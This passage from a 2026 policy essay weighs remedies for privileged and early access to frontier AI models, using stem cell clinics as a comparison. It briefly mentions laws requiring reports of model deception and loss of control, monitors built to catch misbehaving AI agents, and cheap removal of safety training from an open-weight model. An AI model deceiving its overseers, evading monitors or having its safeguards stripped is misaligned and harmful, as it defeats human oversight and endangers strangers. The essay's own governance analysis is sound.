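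Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with, since the most informative facts about a developer's progress are often the ones its competitors most want. A researcher who uses a hosted model to write code learns little about how the company trained it, although a rival could try to train its own model on the answers. But an evaluator who wants to know why progress has accelerated has to see the company's methods. A company can reasonably let many people use the model and show its methods to a few who are bound to confidentiality.

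In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR and said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees received equipment and workspace, and their access was similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions only within categories defined in advance, but it decides whether a given fact belongs in one.

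Even this arrangement does not give outside evaluators quite the same access as insiders. According to Brinsa, METR did not ask for or get the chance to try the unreleased models for its November study. The arrangement also covers only a handful of evaluators whom Anthropic chose, and most independent safety researchers have no internal access.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank examination, in which examiners work inside the banks they oversee. But METR needs Anthropic's continued consent, whereas a bank cannot choose its examiners or end their visit, and the examiners report to a regulator that can penalise the bank. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

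### Private gain by owners and investors

If an internal model helps a company build better products sooner, the company's shares should become more valuable. This benefits the owners, including employees who hold shares, even if they never use the model. Owners normally gain from a company's private technology in this way.

Using an unreleased model for personal business would be different from using it for the company's work. An executive or investor might ask it to pick investments, look for weaknesses in a rival company or prepare for a lawsuit against someone who had only the public version. The reports by Mills and METR concern the companies' own work, such as coding and research, and do not settle whether anyone has done this. They also do not make clear how many executives, directors or investors can use the models. A large investor could, for example, ask for a private demonstration.

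American insider-trading rules would treat some of these uses differently from others. They can punish someone who trades on confidential information in breach of a duty, so an employee who bought shares because she knew about an unannounced model might well break them. It is much less clear that the rules would apply if she instead traded on that model's analysis of published company accounts, because she would be using public facts and a better tool.

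None of the reporting duties in the EU, California or New York targets this kind of gain. A director could make a fortune with an internal model without creating a catastrophic risk or a safety incident. The monitoring systems METR tested are designed to detect misbehaving AI agents, so they might miss an agent that was following a director's instructions for private gain. The best evidence would be the companies' own records of who used each model and for what, which outside evaluators could examine if they had permission.

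## Which medical remedies would work for AI access

Some medical remedies carry over to AI better than others, because the two fields differ in who is at risk and who can see what is going on. They are similar in that regulators did not see the stem cell clinics' records until an inspector arrived, and the same is true of an AI developer's logs.

| Case | Route used | Who benefits | Who bears the harm | Who can see the use | Which response worked |
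|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stem cell clinics | An exemption for same-day surgery | Clinics, perhaps some patients | Patients | The clinic, and the FDA when it inspects | A court order, within about a year in Florida but only after a long appeal in California |
| State stem cell laws and peptides | A changed rule | Sellers and their customers | Patients | Clinics, pharmacies and state boards | An FDA letter stopped Celltex in Texas; the newer rules are untested |
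| Clinics in Próspera and Mexico | A border | Clinics, and patients who can travel | Patients | The clinic | None so far |
| Edited embryos | Secrecy, borders and private money | Parents and investors | The child, perhaps later generations | The scientists involved | Prison stopped He Jiankui for three years |
| Scarce drugs | A lawful exemption | Patients whose doctors know to ask | The patient, and those who go without | The company, the FDA and a review board | Blind allocation, for requests that reached the committee |
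| AI previews | Selection by a developer or government | Chosen companies, and the public when they fix shared software | Strangers, and defenders left off the list | The developer, sometimes the government | Applications in place of invitations, in part |
| Resold AI access | An intermediary | Students, programmers and rival developers | Strangers, and buyers who get a worse model | The relay's operator | None so far |
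| Internal AI models | Employment or ownership | The developer, its staff and shareholders | Strangers | The developer | Outside evaluators, in part |

The three AI rows include no known case of a rich person buying early access to a model for personal use. The privileged users on record are companies, governments and developers' own staff, so a remedy aimed at rich individuals would miss nearly all of them.

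### Where the comparison breaks down

A patient who flies to Roatán for an injection mostly risks his own health, and he can consent to that. A misused AI model endangers strangers who have not consented, so consent forms, a standard safeguard in medicine, would do little. The case for right-to-try laws and legal peptides rests on an adult's freedom to take risks with his own body, so it does not extend to a model that can hurt other people. Embryo editing is the nearest medical parallel, because the edited child cannot consent either.

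Turner counted 2,754 stem cell clinics in 2021, far more than the FDA could watch. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, so a government could post an examiner at each. However, each of those companies has much more bargaining power than a clinic. METR's evaluators, for example, need Anthropic's permission to come back.

A developer can also log what users of a hosted model do and cut off their access. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting model use and found that commercial technology already exists for 15. The ratings are largely one person's judgment, though a second rater who checked seven of them agreed on five. They also assume a cooperative company and a user of low or medium skill. None of the methods was rated adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself.

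Most of these controls no longer work once someone has copied a model's weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model, for less than $200.

AI also changes faster than courts can act. The FDA's case against the California clinics lasted about seven years, while OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. Even a court as quick as the one in Florida might rule after the developer had already replaced the model. AI rules therefore need to set duties in advance and let officials issue orders within days, which a judge can review afterwards.

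Congress has not been quick either. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced one of the most detailed proposals, the FRONTIER Act, in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In December, House Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and seek new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

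### Defining the activity instead of the sale

Stem cell clinics spread by using an exception for surgery. A law that applies only when a developer sells or releases a model leaves a similar gap, because staff and favoured outsiders can use the model first. A better rule would impose duties based on an activity, such as using a model above a set capability level for real work, whether or not anyone pays. The developer would have to assess the model and notify a regulator before its own engineers used it routinely.

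California's SB 53 is a partial remedy. Its definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced by CounselStack, covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish how they decide whether to use a model internally, and to report catastrophic risks from that use, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

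The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still has a gap. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer could describe many previews as evaluations, since early users usually send back comments. OpenAI, for example, wanted feedback from its GPT-5.6 partners. It would be safer to count access as deployment once the third party keeps something useful from it, such as code for its own products.

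The other weak point is that these laws identify frontier models by the computing power used in training. Ansari notes that such thresholds don't count the power used to run a model afterwards. In his example, a capability that normally takes 10^26 training operations might take only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or tries many answers. That model would have used a hundredth of the training computation set as the threshold in SB 53. Regulators could use computing power to decide which models to test, then decide which ones to cover based on the results.

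Too broad a definition would make researchers file a form whenever they checked whether a half-trained model worked. Exempting brief tests by a small team would avoid most of this paperwork.

### A register of early users

The public does not know which 20 or so companies first used GPT-5.6. Under a register, the developer would record each organisation that had access before general release, along with its owners, its purpose, the dates, and any investment or contract linking it to the developer. For an internal model, the developer would record the number of staff with access and the names of any directors or investors among them. This should not cost much, because a developer that hosts a model already issues the accounts and can log their use.

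None of the laws or bills discussed here would create such a register. The FRONTIER Act provides for a public registry of developers, not users. A register would fit RUSI's suggestion to agree on minimum disclosures now, including published criteria for who counts as a trusted partner, and leave formal standards until later.

Publishing every user's name immediately would show attackers whose passwords to steal. The developer could instead give the regulator the names at the start, publish the number and type of users within days, and publish the names once the model was on general release. If the model never reached general release, the developer would need to publish the names on a fixed date, perhaps a year after first use.

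A register's usefulness depends on how precisely it identifies who has access. One that named a bank but not the 300 employees who could log in would not help trace a leak, and one that named a shell company would not identify the person behind it.

### Independent review

Montana lets a company linked to the law's promoters run a review board, and developers pay the board's fees. The FRONTIER Act is stricter. It would require every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain an "independent verification organisation". The government would license these organisations and could revoke a licence if models the organisation had verified proved poorly safeguarded.

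A verifier could access unredacted records at any time and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. At the state level, IAPP's *A view from DC* describes mandatory outside audits as the main difference between Illinois's SB 315 and the California and New York laws.

But the developer would still choose and pay its verifier, so a lenient verifier might win more business, as in Montana. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes putting federal examiners inside the companies, modelled on the oversight of big banks and nuclear plants. This design is better because a company couldn't choose or dismiss its examiners.

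Reviewers also need enough access to find problems. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) defines three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send requests to the model and get minimal information. At the highest, they can examine its internal workings and get comprehensive information. A law that specifies only "appropriate" access, as the EU's code of practice does, leaves room to argue for the lowest level.

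The supply of experts is limited, and they move between employers. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), discloses that one contributor has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives reports under the law. These moves are not improper, but an examiner who hopes to work for a developer next year may be lenient with that developer. A waiting period between the two jobs would help, but it would make examiners harder to recruit.

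These schemes also focus mostly on catastrophic risk. An auditor could approve a developer's safeguards without asking why one bank got a preview and its competitor did not. To address unfair access, the auditor would also need a mandate to examine those decisions.

### Incident reports

AI incident rules have to cover failures of control, such as a stolen login or a user who gets around the safeguards, even if no harm has followed. They cannot depend on complaints from injured people. Someone blinded by a stem cell injection knows who gave it, but a hospital whose network goes down may never learn that the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one.

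The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and some kinds of deception by a model. The people who apparently got into Mythos Preview on its first day used the hosted model, and there is no sign that they accessed the weights, so the developer might not have had to report them under the Act. Adding unauthorised use of any unreleased model to the list would cover such cases. Preview partners should have the same duty to report, because they may notice a lost password before the developer does.

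Someone also has to read the reports. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes a companion proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders of serious incidents. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a November bill for a standing board. Singer and colleagues list the sorting of incident reports among the choices that will shape California's system for years.

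The most likely failure is that incidents go unreported. The California clinics did not properly document harm, and a developer that expects a fine or a fall in its share price has a similar motive to ignore it. Penalties should be much heavier for hiding an incident than for having one.

### Blind allocation and tiered access

Johnson & Johnson's committee chose patients without seeing their names. An AI developer cannot do the same, because a model's danger depends on who is using it. But the developer could have one team verify each applicant's identity and security, and then have a separate panel judge anonymous applications by written criteria, such as how many people rely on the software and how fast the applicant can repair it.

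This would help a regional hospital or a small software project with no contacts at the developer. It would make no difference for the biggest applicants, because any panel would recognise the maker of a browser with billions of users.

Scarcity matters less than it did with daratumumab, because a hosted model can serve many users if the developer has enough chips. Admitting everyone who meets a standard usually makes more sense than ranking applicants, and most recent proposals take this approach.

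| Proposal | How it sorts access | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| *Asymmetry by Design* | Promote low-risk cyber capabilities widely, manage medium-risk ones, deny high-risk ones to all but a few defenders | Mainly the developer |
| *MAIAM* | Open models for learning, identified users for research, vetted organisations for frontier models | Regulators or an independent evaluation body |
| NTI | Biological AI tools by level of risk, users by legitimacy | Whoever manages the tool |
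| Third Way | Defenders of critical infrastructure before everyone else, after mandatory vetting | Government |

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) is the most useful of these for software flaws, because it also considers whether a defender can use the model safely. A hospital with two IT staff may be important but unable to keep a powerful hacking tool secure. In one of the paper's schemes for such cases, the operator keeps the model and uses it to test other organisations' systems as a service. The hospital gets a list of flaws to fix, but no login that could be stolen.

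*MAIAM* assigns a system to the highest tier indicated by any one criterion, so a developer cannot get a hacking model into the open tier by calling it educational. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) adds criteria for judging whether a user is legitimate. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* would make any decision to block a model temporary and reversible.

A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would give some outsiders a claim to access. It would require developers to provide controlled access to eligible maintainers of critical open-source software, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). This requirement would protect a volunteer who maintains a widely used program better than an invitation does, because the developer could not exclude him merely because he lacks contacts.

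Access tiers can still favour the powerful if large companies help write the criteria. The tiers need a published standard, a deadline for decisions and an appeal to someone other than the person who refused access.

### Customer checks by intermediaries

Google's advertising ban showed that an intermediary can act against thousands of clinics at once. The AI equivalents are cloud companies, account suppliers, payment firms and preview partners' contractors. Each would have to check who its customers are, keep records and pass on warnings.

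Proposals for vetting AI users are usually modeled on banking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that American banks must form a "reasonable belief" that they know each customer's true identity, and suggests that developers could vet users of dual-use models similarly. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose three tiers of checks for biological AI. They argue that filters work badly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do, so it is better to vet the scientist. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have cloud companies vet anyone who rents enough computing power to train a frontier model.

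Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers evaded the rule by splitting their money across several days or accounts. The thousands of lightly used accounts that Anthropic blamed for distillation look like the same tactic. Checks therefore have to connect accounts that share a payer, device or pattern of requests. Ansari adds that this is harder for everyday use than for training, because software sends huge numbers of small requests.

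Some developers have promised to screen customers, but a promise is weak evidence of adequate protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that offers identity screening for heavy users and limits on access to the model weights. It scores that framework 0% for proof that its containment measures would be sufficient.

Identity checks burden honest users, and a relay in Beijing can ignore an American rule. Both are reasons to apply the strictest duties to the most dangerous models and to intermediaries within a court's jurisdiction, such as a preview partner that lends its account to a contractor. The partner should be held responsible for what the contractor does.

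### Rules that follow a firm abroad

The FDA could do little about an American doctor who carried out mitochondrial replacement in Mexico. An AI developer is easier to regulate across borders because it controls the servers wherever the user is. The law could apply the same duties to a developer's foreign branches and to any customer that an American person or company controls.

SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person who controls, is controlled by, or shares a controller with another. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates' revenue and spending too, so a developer could not avoid the thresholds by splitting itself up. But the FRONTIER Act's definition mentions control "through an intermediary" and leaves out direct control, so a court might have to decide whether an ordinary subsidiary counts. Neither law requires a developer to check who owns its customers.

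Export controls reach further but have been blunt. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for advanced chips and certain model weights, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). The Trump administration dropped it that May. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic applied by nationality, so it covered the company's own foreign engineers. Two weeks later the government had to exempt them and the foreign employees of trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

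Nationality is a poor guide to danger. Restricting access by nationality cut off ENISA, a defender, and would not stop an American from misusing a model at home. Rules based on who ultimately controls the customer would be more precise, but they depend on foreign company registers that may be incomplete. They also would not control models already downloaded or offered by foreign developers.

### Licences and whistleblowers

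A medical board can take away a doctor's licence, but AI engineers are not licensed. To copy this remedy, a government would have to create a licensed role, such as an officer who personally approves every grant of early access and could lose their licence. A developer could not release a model to preview partners without the officer's approval.

No proposal here does this for engineers or executives. The draft Great American AI Act comes closest. It would license the outside verifiers and has a separate section on whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

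Licensing would probably achieve little for AI access, since state medical boards seldom disciplined doctors over stem cell treatments. An AI licensing board would also start without an agreed standard of practice, and most of the people best qualified to write one work for the developers.

Protecting employees who report wrongdoing looks more promising. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have already told journalists that they fear their companies' strongest models. A legal way to report to a regulator would let them describe the evidence without leaking it. The protection should cover reports about who is using a model as well as about catastrophic risk.

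### A moratorium

Banning only the release of a model would prolong employees' exclusive access to it, so a moratorium meant to deal with early access has to cover internal use too.

Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and each renewal would need fresh findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These short, renewable orders seem better suited to AI than the ten-year pause that scientific societies want for embryo editing, because ten years covers many generations of models.

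Other proposals overlap with it. A bipartisan bill sponsored by Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want a similar power and a duty of care for AI companies.

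An emergency order requires evidence of imminent danger, so it would not apply to a model that only gave insiders an unfair advantage. Officials might also renew orders out of habit. A pause in one country does not bind developers elsewhere. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes enforcing a wider pause by letting only approved users rent large amounts of computing power, but a government with its own chips could continue development.

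### A hypothetical case

In a hypothetical case with no known precedent, an American billionaire's investment office owns a small Luxembourg company that calls itself a security research firm. The firm asks an American developer for hosted access to an unreleased model and offers to report any flaws it finds. The office's real aim is to find weaknesses in listed companies' software and bet against their shares. The developer agrees without asking who owns the firm.

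| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Would it catch the office? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force but voluntary | Only if the developer took part and officials looked behind the firm |
| June export directive | Lifted on June 30 | It would have blocked the firm's foreign staff in June, but not now |
| SB 53 | In force | Probably not; its reports concern the model and its risks, not who the users are |
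| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Probably not, and the developer could call the access an evaluation |
| Identity check on the account holder | Developer's choice | No, because the firm is real |
| Check on the firm's ultimate owner | No general duty | Yes, unless someone else posed as the owner |
| Register with owners and financial ties | Not law | Yes, if a regulator read it |
| Access tiers based on purpose | Developers' own programmes | Yes, if the developer compared the stated purpose with actual use |
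| Blind allocation alone | Not in use for AI | No, because it would hide the owner |
| Emergency suspension | Bill | No, unless catastrophe was imminent |

Current rules would probably miss the office. An ownership check would work best because it comes before any access, and the register would give a regulator a second chance to catch the office. If both failed, the developer's logs might show a supposed research firm studying the software of companies it had no permission to test. The developer could then close the account the same day.

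The case would be harder if the billionaire had invested in the developer, because he might ask for a private demonstration and never appear as a customer. Only a register that covered internal access would record the demonstration. It would also be harder if the developer sent the firm a copy of the weights, because nobody could take them back, whatever the logs recorded. Rules for unreleased models should therefore forbid handing over weights for an ordinary preview.

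### Incumbents, defenders and foreign models

Controls may protect the companies that already dominate AI. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that big companies had seen the White House's review rules while open-source developers were largely left out. The main problem there is secrecy, and publishing the rules would fix much of it. Tech Policy Press suggests a public screen that developers could use to find out whether they face review.

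Compliance costs are a smaller worry if the thresholds are high. The FRONTIER Act's audits apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. Even if an audit cost $5 million a year, three years of audits would add at most 1.5% to that spending. The thresholds would need to stay high enough to exempt small laboratories.

The danger from governments is harder to dismiss. An official who approves each user can reward friends and punish critics, and the events of June showed how little a developer can do about it. RUSI recommends limits familiar from computer security, such as granting access only to those who need it and only for a fixed time. The FRONTIER Act would apply the same idea to shutdowns by requiring written findings, expiry dates and court review. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits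 and incident reports, which would remove a check on the federal government just as it gained new powers.

Slow checks may hurt defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* warns of an "offensive overhang", in which attackers use AI freely while restrictions hold defenders back. The AI proposals could copy the emergency route in expanded access, where approval comes by telephone and the paperwork follows. A hospital under attack could get access to a powerful model the same way, with every request logged and reviewed afterwards. For routine applications, a deadline of a week or two would stop a developer from effectively refusing them by delaying a decision.

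Users may also get around a restriction, as Celltex's patients did by going abroad. AI users can do so without travelling, by downloading an open-weight model or buying access through a relay. This is a good reason not to restrict ordinary models or shut out whole countries whose defenders could pass the same checks as Americans. It is a weaker reason not to briefly restrict a model well ahead of anything people can download. Once an equally dangerous open-weight model exists, the restriction mostly burdens people who obey it, and the developer should lift it.
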